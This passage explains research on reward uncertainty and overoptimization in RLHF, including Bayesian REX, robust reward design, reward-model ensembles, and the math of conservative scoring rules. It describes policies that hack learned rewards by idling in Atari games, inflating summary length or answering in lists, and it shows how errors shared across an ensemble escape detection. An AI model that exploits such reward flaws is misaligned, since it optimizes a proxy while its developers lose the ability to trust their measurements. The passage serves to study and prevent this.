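To sample the posterior, the computer starts with random weights and repeatedly proposes a small change. It accepts any change that makes the weights more probable given the rankings and the prior. It accepts other changes with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. The weights it holds after each step are samples from the posterior. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. The older method, which trains a player for every candidate, needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for one sample, so 100,000 would take more than a century.

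The posterior also gives a lower bound on a policy's performance. The researchers ran a policy 100 times, averaged its feature totals, and multiplied the result by each sampled set of weights to get a distribution of estimates of the policy's total reward. The 95% lower bound is the value that 95% of these estimates exceed. If the posterior is right, there is a 95% chance that the policy's true expected reward is at least that high.

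### Policies that exploit the learned reward

If a learned reward gives a little for every moment of play, a policy can exploit it by staying alive without doing anything. Brown and colleagues tested for this with a policy that never pressed a button. They compared it with policies trained to various levels on the real game score. Of these, the table shows the most fully trained. Predicted rewards are comparable only within a game.

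| Game | Policy | True score | Average predicted reward | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Trained on the real score | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout | Trained on the real score | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | Trained on the real score | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
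| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 2,472 | 842.5 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing ranked first by average predicted return but last by the lower bound. The idle game ran for nearly 100,000 steps before the emulator stopped it. Some sampled rewards gave an idle step a slightly positive value and others a slightly negative one, and over so many steps these small differences added up to a very wide range of predicted returns.

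In Seaquest, the lower bound failed because it favored a long game in which the player did nothing. The average predicted reward per step was about 0.025 both for doing nothing and for playing well, and at least 95% of the sampled rewards gave the idle game a positive total. Over 100,000 steps, the idle game therefore got a far higher bound than any real play could earn in about 2,000. The posterior contained little doubt that idling was good, so a cautious rule could not correct the error. Carey's robot failed for the same reason, since all its hypotheses favored the risky act.

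Breakout shows the opposite error, as the pot of gold did in Lavaland. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 401, although the best recording had scored only 32. No recording had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out reward functions that penalized hitting those bricks. The lower bound therefore ranked this policy last, and a developer who relied on it would have chosen the policy that scored 41.

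A little more feedback corrected both errors. In Seaquest, adding one ranked recording of idle play lowered the idle policy's bound from 842.5 to −578. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one recording of the excellent policy, ranked best, and one of the idle policy, ranked worst. The excellent policy's bound rose from −370 to 289, and the idle policy's bound fell to −13.5. But the researchers chose these recordings because they already knew which policies to worry about.

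These tests also put little pressure on the lower bound, because the researchers wrote the idle policy themselves and trained no policy to score well on the bound. The policies they did train optimized the posterior's average reward or its single most probable reward, which ignores the uncertainty. These policies beat the best recording in all five games tested. But in Beam Rider, the bound overrated a policy that had optimized a reward from the same posterior, which hints at what might happen if a policy optimized the bound directly. Over the first 2,000 steps, the policy trained on the learned reward had a lower bound of 38.1 and scored 649, while a policy trained on the real score had a bound of only 19.5 and scored 2,135.

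Brown and colleagues compared their posterior with methods that take less computation. An ensemble of five reward networks rated doing nothing below all the partly trained policies in every game, including Seaquest. But in three games its lower bound also placed the best of those policies below the worst. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network, and the variation in the network's output serves as the measure of uncertainty. It failed to detect the idle policy in three games. No method was best at everything, and Bayesian REX's bounds depend on good features, thorough sampling and accurate rankings. In these experiments the rankings came from the real game score, so they contained no human errors.

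### Asking the designer about the right cases

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) used a posterior over reward functions to decide what to ask the designer. Engineers usually revise a reward function when they find a situation where it fails, and some failures appear only after deployment. The paper's system looks for such situations during development and shows them to the designer, who then revises the reward.

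The system starts with the likelihood from inverse reward design and treats every version of the reward as evidence. It scores a possible new environment M by its expected information gain:

gain(M) = (entropy of the posterior now) − (expected entropy after the designer's answer for M)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In the shortcut example, the robot has two equally likely values for the unfamiliar cell, which is one bit of entropy. The designer's response to a map that contains the cell could reveal which value is correct, a gain of one bit, while a map without the cell would gain nothing. Because the cell's value is uncertain, worst-case planning steers the robot away from it, and choosing maps by information gain directs the designer's attention to it.

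The designer can answer with one reward that works in all the environments so far, or with a separate reward for the new environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) introduced the second approach, in which the computer infers a common reward from the separate ones. This is easier for the designer, who no longer has to account for every environment at once.

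He and Dragan tested the system on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, its questions led to better driving in new environments than random questions or questions about the environments that looked hardest, those with the closest obstacles. In one revealing case, the current reward made the car crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

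The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards. The system's questions led to the fewest violations on average, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Some of the situations the system proposed also exposed bad driving that didn't count as a violation, including near-collisions.

A separate program does this information-seeking by choosing questions during development, and the car has no way to ask any on the road. The program can also propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so if the simulator contained no lava, none of the questions would involve lava. Inverse reward design's caution has the advantage that it still works when the robot meets something nobody thought to simulate.

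### What made these posteriors tractable

All these systems described rewards with few features: six for the car, 64 for the Atari games, and at most 50 in Lavaland. *Inverse Reward Design* and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* also relied on known dynamics, the rules that predict what each action will do. The driving system used these rules to solve up to 32,000 planning problems for each question, which took about four minutes. Bayesian REX inferred the reward without them, but it could run each policy in the game 100 times to observe the results.

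*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the same model, lists two further requirements: the features must be specified in advance, and the robot must know which proxies the designer chose from. If the robot assumes that the designer considered and rejected a reward that never occurred to her, it will infer a preference that her choice doesn't show.

Free text has no short list of features that covers what people care about. Developers can take features from a language model, as Bayesian REX took them from a trained network, but a posterior over the last layer can represent only some kinds of doubt. For responses y and y′ with features φ(y) and φ(y′), the variance of the difference in reward is

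(φ(y) − φ(y′))ᵀ Σ (φ(y) − φ(y′))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. If the features don't distinguish a true statement from a plausible falsehood, this variance is zero. Every reward in the posterior then scores the two responses equally, however few comparisons the developers have collected.

Novelty is also harder to interpret in text. Lava stood out because everything else on the map was familiar. Almost every long response is a sequence of words that no rater has seen, so a language model that avoided everything new could write almost no long responses. The features therefore have to distinguish the novelty that matters.

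Planning is also harder, because finding the best response under each candidate reward might take a separate training run. This rules out the planning step in inverse reward design. Bayesian REX's approach transfers more easily because it uses comparisons, which avoid that step. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar posterior to features from language models, using pairs of more and less toxic text in five rounds. When they trained a model on the posterior's average after the first round, it avoided toxicity by producing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. Training on the averages from later rounds did not have this effect. The first posterior was wide enough to signal the problem, but training on its average discarded that uncertainty.

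## Combining five reward models conservatively: Coste and colleagues, 2023

An ensemble represents doubt about a reward more simply than a posterior does. Coste and colleagues were the first to study whether ensembles curb overoptimization in language models. They trained five reward models and tried three rules for combining their scores. The two conservative rules removed most or all of the decline in quality that optimizing a single reward model produces.

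### Five copies that differ by chance

The team trained all five reward models from the same pretrained language model, with the same comparisons and settings. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the comparisons and the starting weights of the output layer, the layer that turns the network's internal features into a score. The team used the full dataset for each model because training on less of it makes a reward model worse.

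These small differences had large effects. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each of the five reward models separately, some runs led to overoptimization and others did not. Loss on held-out comparisons, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, did not predict which ones would. Optimizing against the model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did. A developer who trains only one reward model therefore risks overoptimization and can't tell from held-out loss whether it will happen.

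Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how far such copies disagree. They trained ten output layers on top of one shared 2-billion-parameter network and scored benchmark responses on a scale of 1 to 20. For the preferred responses to chat prompts, the median variance across the ten scores was 3.81, a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this variance arose because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Shifting the zero point doesn't change the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and the median variance of that gap was 1.38. On reasoning problems, the median variance was 4.44 for the preferred responses' scores but 0.01 for the gap, so the ten reward models typically differed there in little except the zero point.

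The spread among five reward models trained with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance during training. The models are not samples from a posterior, and their spread can be small even where the comparisons don't determine the reward, if they all happen to generalize in the same way.

### Three rules for combining the scores

If R₁ to R_k are the scores that k reward models give a response, the three rules are

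mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

variance rule: mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the price of disagreement. The paper's names for the two cautious rules are worst-case optimization (the minimum) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (the variance rule). Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

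| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance rule, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.0 | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Response B | 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 1.3, 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.09 |

The mean ranks A first, and both cautious rules rank B first. B is the better choice if A exploits a flaw that the other four reward models share, but if the fifth reward model is the faulty one, the cautious rules reject the better response. The variance rule ranks B first only when λ, the weight it gives to disagreement, is above about 0.19.

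Suppose a response C gets 1.0 from four reward models and 5.0 from the last. Its mean is 1.8, higher than that of A or B, so a policy trained on the mean can score well by exploiting an error in a single model. The minimum is 1.0, unaffected by the high score. The variance rule gives C 0.52, lower than any of its five scores, because the rule penalizes disagreement in either direction.

Both cautious rules are sensitive to how the developer scales the scores. If one copy's scores all run three points below the others', the minimum will nearly always be that copy's score, and the ensemble will behave like a single reward model. Adding copies also makes the minimum more cautious. When scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten lies 1.54 below it. Doubling every reward doubles the gap between the mean and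 the minimum but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one reward scale may not suit another.

Like the uncertainty penalties in the off-switch game, these rules give the policy no incentive to consult anyone. The variance rule gives it a single number for each option, 0.66 for A and 1.09 for B, which doesn't show that the scores for A conflicted.

### Results with best-of-n

The experiment followed the gold-and-proxy design. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. It labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the team trained one set of proxies on the clean labels and another on the same labels with 25% flipped. The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring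 them took about 700 hours of computing on an A100, a data-center graphics processor.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75% (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The minimum and the variance rule (with λ = 0.5) showed no overoptimization in either setting. The mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy, as its gold score peaked and then declined as n grew.

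The clean-label result is the weaker evidence because there was little overoptimization to prevent. Without label noise, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe at all at the values of n they could feasibly run.

Percentage gains on a reward scale are also hard to interpret because the zero point is arbitrary, so win rates are easier to read. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the gold model scored the response chosen by the minimum rule above a single reward model's choice 58.3% of the time. The variance rule won 58.2% of the time and the mean 57.8%. The mean did almost as well as the conservative rules even though it had overoptimized, so most of the benefit at this n came from using five reward models instead of one. The case for the conservative rules is that the mean's score was already declining as n increased, while theirs were not.

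Averaging the five reward models helps because their errors partly cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for how much averaging reduces the variance of the error. With five models, the variance falls to 20% of a single model's if the errors are independent, but only to 60% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

Ensembles remained useful as the reward models grew. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, about as large as the policy, the ensemble mean won 72.3% of comparisons against single reward models of the same size, and the variance rule won 73.8%. More training data raised the scores of both ensembles and single reward models, but a gap between them remained.

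### Results with reinforcement learning

The team also trained the policy for 3,000 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it, with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it lowered its final score.

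This result is the best evidence that the copies' disagreement is informative. Unlike a KL penalty, a cautious ensemble rule mainly penalizes changes that the copies score differently, so the policy can still move where they agree. The small KL penalty is then needed only for errors that the disagreement doesn't reveal.

Combining the reward models conservatively also mattered more in policy training than in best-of-n. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat policies trained on single reward models only 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Policies trained on the minimum won 57.9% of the time, and those trained with the variance rule won 59.0%. With the largest proxies, the win rate was 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance rule.

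Coste and colleagues tracked the variance of the five scores during training. With noisy labels, it grew to about two and a half times its starting value when the policy optimized the mean, but rose by only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. This fits the idea that a policy drifts towards responses on which the reward models disagree when nothing penalizes disagreement. But the variance rule trains the policy to avoid disagreement, so low variance at the end doesn't by itself show that the policy avoided errors, which only the gold score can show.

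The results changed little under other settings. Four reward models did about as well as five, though three did noticeably worse. Many values of λ worked. The ensembles kept their advantage with 35% of the labels flipped, and their scores remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. They conclude from the longer runs that ensembles remove the need to stop training early, which is a strong claim to base on one proxy size and one KL weight.

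All of these scores measure agreement with the gold model, not with people, and the paper's sample responses show why this matters. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated that it was a major hub until it ran out of space. The policy trained with the variance rule wrote a tidier answer but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, and the policy trained on the minimum placed it 43 miles away. Seattle-Tacoma airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. The ensemble reduced the repetition, which some of its reward models scored higher than others did, but small reward models have little basis for checking a distance, and combining five of them does not change that.

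### Later tests of the same rules

Running five reward models during training takes five times the memory and computation of running one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced these requirements by sharing one network among three output layers and taking the minimum of their scores. The shared network did about as well as three complete reward models in their tests, which used a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also applies the minimum to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. That method trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and treats the change in each response's probability as an implied reward.

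Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting new comparisons and retraining. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with the same gold model and built an ensemble from the reward models of successive rounds. Taking the mean of their scores did not significantly outperform using the latest reward model alone. Training a single new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. When the reward models were enlarged from 70 million to 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum improved more than the other methods and came close to training on all the comparisons. An important difference from the original design is that each reward model was trained on different data, and the older ones were never trained on responses like those of the current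 policy. Still, the results suggest that when fresh human judgments are available, collecting them helps more than combining old reward models cautiously.

Banerjee and colleagues obtained a more discouraging result for the variance rule. They trained policies with PPO and counted how often a trained policy was no better than the starting model, according to the same AlpacaFarm gold model. At the loosest limit on KL divergence, this happened to a 7-billion-parameter policy 64.3% of the time with an ordinary reward and 62.3% of the time with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. For a smaller policy, the rates were 37.8% and 37.2%. The penalty had almost no effect whether they used 5, 10 or 20 scores to estimate the variance.

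The test was not a close replication, though. The penalty was applied to one output layer's score rather than the mean of several, so the policy lost the benefit of averaging. The output layers also shared a network, which limits how much they can differ. And λ was only 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the best-of-n results. In the example above, A would still rank over B with λ at 0.1.

Banerjee and colleagues did better by dividing each response's lead over a baseline by the variance of its score, so that an uncertain lead moves the policy less. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, this cut the failure rate to 4.7%, so the copies' disagreement contained information that subtracting a small amount had not captured. They also proved that, for small updates and normally distributed errors, a policy minimizes its risk of ending up worse than it started if it limits its movement according to the uncertainty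 of the rewards instead of by KL divergence. Dividing by the variance approximates this.

### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues chose their rules because similar ones had worked in other areas of machine learning. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) showed that all three rules follow from one formula. The paper contains no experiments, but it clarifies what each rule assumes.

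They start from a probability distribution p over the reward r of a response. For an ensemble, p can simply give each of the five scores a probability of one fifth. They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with any other distribution q in order to make the reward look worse, but who pays for the change. The response's effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

minimum over q of: E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p)

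Here E_q[r] is the average reward under q. The adversary has to stay close to p when β is large, but can put nearly all the probability on the worst score when β is small.

The solution takes a few lines. Define q\*, a version of p that leans towards low rewards:

q\*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = −β log(q\*(r)/p(r)) − β log C. Substituting this for r in the adversary's objective turns it into

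−β log C + β · KL(q ‖ q\*)

The adversary controls only the KL term, which is never negative and is zero when q equals q\*. The lowest value is therefore

effective reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The three rules now follow:

- **Mean.** When β is very large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β. Its average is 1 − E[r]/β, whose logarithm is close to −E[r]/β, so the effective reward approaches E[r].
- **Minimum.** When β is very small, the lowest score dominates the average. For five scores with a single lowest value m, the effective reward is close to m + β log 5, which approaches m.
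- **Variance rule.** If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Applying the formula to responses A and B shows how the rules relate, and where the variance rule goes wrong:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula, A | Exact formula, B | Variance rule, A | Variance rule, B |
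|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | 1.02 | −5.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −0.98 | 0.92 | −68.76 | 0.10 |

The exact formula and the variance rule agree when β is large. At β = 1, the exact formula penalizes A more, because four high scores and one very low one are far from a normal distribution. When β is small, the exact formula never goes below A's lowest score of −1.0, while the variance rule falls far below it. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the five scores could justify a value that low.

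Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, so that developers would not have to tune λ. The KL weight that worked in the 2023 experiments, 0.01, gives λ = 50, which is a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best with best-of-n. It would produce the absurd score in the last row of the table. They acknowledge that the two quantities play different roles and need not be equal. Their derivation therefore explains the form of the penalty, but developers still have to find its size by experiment.

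### Why uncertainty lowers the reward

The same paper contains a second derivation, which follows Bayes' rule and has no adversary. It leads to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a response with reward r counts as a success with probability e^(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Take the reference model's probabilities as the prior and update on success. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), which is exactly the ideal solution of KL-penalized training. If r is uncertain, the calculation uses the average of e^(r/β) instead, and the effective reward becomes

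β log E_p[e^(r/β)]

This formula has neither minus sign. Because the exponential curve bends upward, high scores raise this average by more than low scores reduce it, so the effective reward is never below the mean. For a normal distribution, the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β), so the penalty becomes a bonus of the same size. With β = 1, response A gets 1.75 and B gets 1.11, so A leads by more than it does under the mean.

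A developer who wants the highest expected reward would use neither formula. The training objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and the uncertain reward enters it without an exponential, so only its mean matters. The same five scores can therefore justify a bonus, a penalty or no adjustment. Uncertainty justifies a penalty only when the developer also decides to guard against bad outcomes more than their probabilities alone would warrant, which is the decision the adversary represents.

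Selecting for high scores also selects for noise, which is a reason to discount uncertain scores even without any special aversion to risk. If true rewards are normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1, and the noise is normal and independent, a response that scores 3 has an average true reward of 1.5 when the noise also has a variance of 1, and only 0.75 when it has a variance of 3. A proper posterior mean would already include this correction, but the mean of five retrained networks need not include it. The correction differs from the variance rule because it depends on the score as well as the variance. It pulls an uncertain score of −3 up towards zero, whereas the variance rule would push it further down.

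A penalty may therefore help partly by compensating for a poor posterior. Hahami and colleagues similarly suggest that the freely chosen λ may have compensated for errors in the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. If so, the best λ will differ between ensembles, so a value that worked in one experiment offers little guidance for another.

### Estimating a variance from five scores

The variance rule also depends on a variance that is hard to estimate from five scores. For normally distributed scores, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from K of them is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% when K is 5. If the true variance is 1, one estimate in ten will fall below 0.18 or above 2.37. With λ = 0.5, two equally uncertain responses could easily receive penalties of 0.1 and 1.1. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51 reward models, and 10% would take 201. The estimate also depends on the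 formula. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K, as Hahami and colleagues do to remove a bias in small samples, raises A's variance from 1.40 to 1.75.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the effect of this noise in a simulation where they knew the true rewards and variances. They used the ideal form of their own method, which limits how far the policy moves according to the variances. With exact variances, the resulting policy was no better than its starting point in 0.8% of trials. This rose to 2.3% with variances estimated from five reward models, and to 5.2% with three. Ignoring the uncertainty gave 3.4%, which was better than estimating it from three reward models.

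Strong selection makes the problem worse, because it favors responses on which the reward models happen to agree. Suppose the five models' errors were independent and each model was equally likely to overrate or underrate a response. All five would still overrate one response in 32, or about 390 of the 12,500 in the largest best-of-n test. The minimum score for those responses would still be too high, and the variance rule would not help where the five errors were also similar in size.

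## When all the reward models make the same mistake: the Google study of 2023

An ensemble can reveal an error only if some of its members don't make it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and Google Research tested how often this happens. They built more varied ensembles than Coste and colleagues had, trained them on human judgments, and examined what the optimized policies wrote. The ensembles beat single reward models in nearly every comparison, but the policies still developed habits that every member of an ensemble scored highly, such as answering in lists.

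### Twenty-five reward models per task

The team pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text each copy learned from. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, in five groups that each shared a pretrained copy.

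There were three tasks:

- **Dialogue.** Raters had chosen the more helpful of two replies from an assistant.
- **Summaries.** Raters had chosen the better of two summaries of a Reddit post.
- **Factual summaries.** The reward model learned from labeled examples whether one text follows from another, and then scored whether a news summary was true to its article.

The team evaluated the policies with an even larger T5 reward model trained on the same data. Because this model might share the smaller models' errors, they also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the reward data, to compare responses.

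### Underspecification

The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, they matched raters' choice of summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But their scores differed from one another much more on the responses that optimization produced. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure allow many solutions that perform equally well on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones.

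The researchers measured this by having one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries and using others to score its choice. When the chooser had 3 billion parameters, its average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the chosen one. Reward models with the same pretraining gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, which removes about 11% of the apparent gain, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35, which removes about 24%.

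Reward models with different pretraining also chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for those with the same pretraining. Smaller models, with 220 million parameters, agreed more often, at 30% and 59% respectively.

Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models as training went on. Every 2,000 steps, the team sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. Pretraining determines which features a reward model can easily use, so models that share it tend to generalize in similar ways where the preference data doesn't determine which text is better.

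### Centering the rewards

A developer can compare scores from different reward models only if the models share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula leaves that point arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Subtracting each model's overall average score does not remove the differences between prompts.

Suppose one reward model scores the preferred response 5 and the rejected one 3, while another scores them 1 and −1. Both predict that 88% of raters will prefer the first response. But the second model's scores are 4 points lower, so the minimum always comes from that model, regardless of what either has learned about quality. The median has the same problem in larger ensembles. The mean avoids it because changing a model's zero point shifts the mean score of every response to a prompt by the same amount.

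Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty during training:

η · (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))²

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is 0.01. The penalty is 0.64 for scores of 5 and 3, and zero for scores of 1 and −1. It therefore pushes every reward model to center each pair on zero while leaving the gap between the two responses free to fit the data. The factuality reward models did not need it, because their training data labeled each example separately and so fixed the zero point.

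### How much the ensembles helped

One kind of ensemble combined five reward models with different pretraining, and the other combined five that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. The table shows how often the larger T5 judge rated the selected response above one from the starting policy when the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

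| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
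| Dialogue, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

At the largest size, using five reward models with the same pretraining instead of one cut the share of summaries that lost to the starting policy from 14.7% to 12.7%. Using five with different pretraining cut it to 10.0%, but pretraining five models takes more compute than pretraining one. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining did about as well on summaries as one 3-billion-parameter model, and slightly better on dialogue. The single model has fewer parameters than the five combined and needs only one pretraining run.

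The cautious scoring rules added little. With the largest reward models and different pretraining, scoring by the mean won 90.0% of summary comparisons, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, and the minimum 88.3%. The cautious rules helped only with smaller reward models on summaries, and only slightly.

Ensembles also did better than single reward models when PaLM 2 rated the outputs. In these ratings, varying the pretraining made a significant difference for summaries but not for dialogue.

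Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n did, and some of them got worse, according to the T5 judge's scores. The clearest case was dialogue with the smallest reward models. When the team halved the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025, the judge's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained on single reward models. It fell from 1.50 to 0.04 for ensembles with shared pretraining, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for ensembles with different pretraining. At the two larger sizes, the T5 judge's scores showed no such decline for ensembles with different pretraining.

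Evaluations with PaLM 2 showed more decline than those with the T5 judge, even though the team used PaLM 2 only with the largest reward models. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can evidently miss some of their errors.

### Habits that the ensembles rewarded

The team then looked for ways the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the starting policy's responses and the training data. They found five such differences, all in policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models. They compared policies trained on an ensemble's mean with policies trained on each of its five members, which had been pretrained differently.

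In dialogue, the policies began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human comparisons, but about 50% of the policies' replies after training on the ensemble.

In the Reddit task, summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the trained summaries were far longer and copied far more than any in the comparisons.

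In the factual task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. A summary with few specific claims is less likely to contradict its article. All the reward models rewarded this strategy, which may be why ensembles barely improved on single models in this task.

The evidence that the members shared an error is weaker for lists than for the other habits. Lists reached about 50% of replies in only three of the five policies trained on single members, whereas training on any single member made Reddit summaries much longer and factual summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. Averaging the members' scores can favor lists even when some members don't, and the team did not show whether a more cautious rule would have prevented the lists. All the judges were automatic, so we don't know how much people would have minded each habit.

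### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. For a reward model, the boundary lies where two responses are about equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy away from this boundary, into regions where every member of the ensemble extrapolates the same way.

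Suppose people like a summary slightly more for each extra ten words, up to about thirty extra words, and less after that. The training summaries differ in length by only about ten words. Five reward models learn from them that ten extra words are worth 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 points. The mean predicted bonus is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.014 at ten extra words, and 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.42 at 300 extra words.

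The disagreement and the reward have both grown thirtyfold, so subtracting one standard deviation still leaves about 5.6 points for a summary that people would dislike. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, the penalized reward keeps rising until the summary is 10,000 words too long. Subtracting one standard deviation would remove the incentive to lengthen the summary only if the standard deviation of the five slopes were larger than their mean, which would require much more disagreement about whether length is good.

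Adding more members to the ensemble doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from optimizing a proxy carry over to the gold reward if the two rewards are close enough on the starting model's responses, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models from different training runs helps. But as the number of runs grows, the average approaches the average over all possible runs, which still contains any error they all share.

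Afrin and Shihab separate the two kinds of error explicitly. Suppose each reward model's score is the true quality, plus an error c that all J models share, plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement depends only on u, the error specific to each model, and not on c, the error they share. With five models, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the mean's error has a variance of 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. With no shared error and Var(u) = 1, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble therefore disagrees ten times as much as the first, although its error variance is about a fifth as large.

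They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount, and every model's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. When all five reward models rate long summaries highly, long summaries may be better or all five models may be wrong. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can show which.

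A single outside judge is imperfect evidence because it makes errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that when these errors are independent of the ensemble's, they look exactly like errors that all the reward models share, so the audit overstates the amount of shared error. They recommend comparing two judges whose errors are independent of each other, such as an exact checker and a separate language model. The T5 judge in the Google study could instead hide shared errors, because it had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models.

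Shared errors also make disagreement among reward models less useful for deciding when an assistant should defer to people. If the models all wrongly favored longer summaries, an assistant that consulted people whenever its models disagreed would have no reason to ask whether a user wanted one.

### Why Coste and colleagues got a better result

The cautious rules that Coste and colleagues tested largely eliminated overoptimization, even though their five reward models shared one pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues found this to be the less robust design. A lack of variety in the Google ensembles therefore can't explain why the Google study got a less favorable result.

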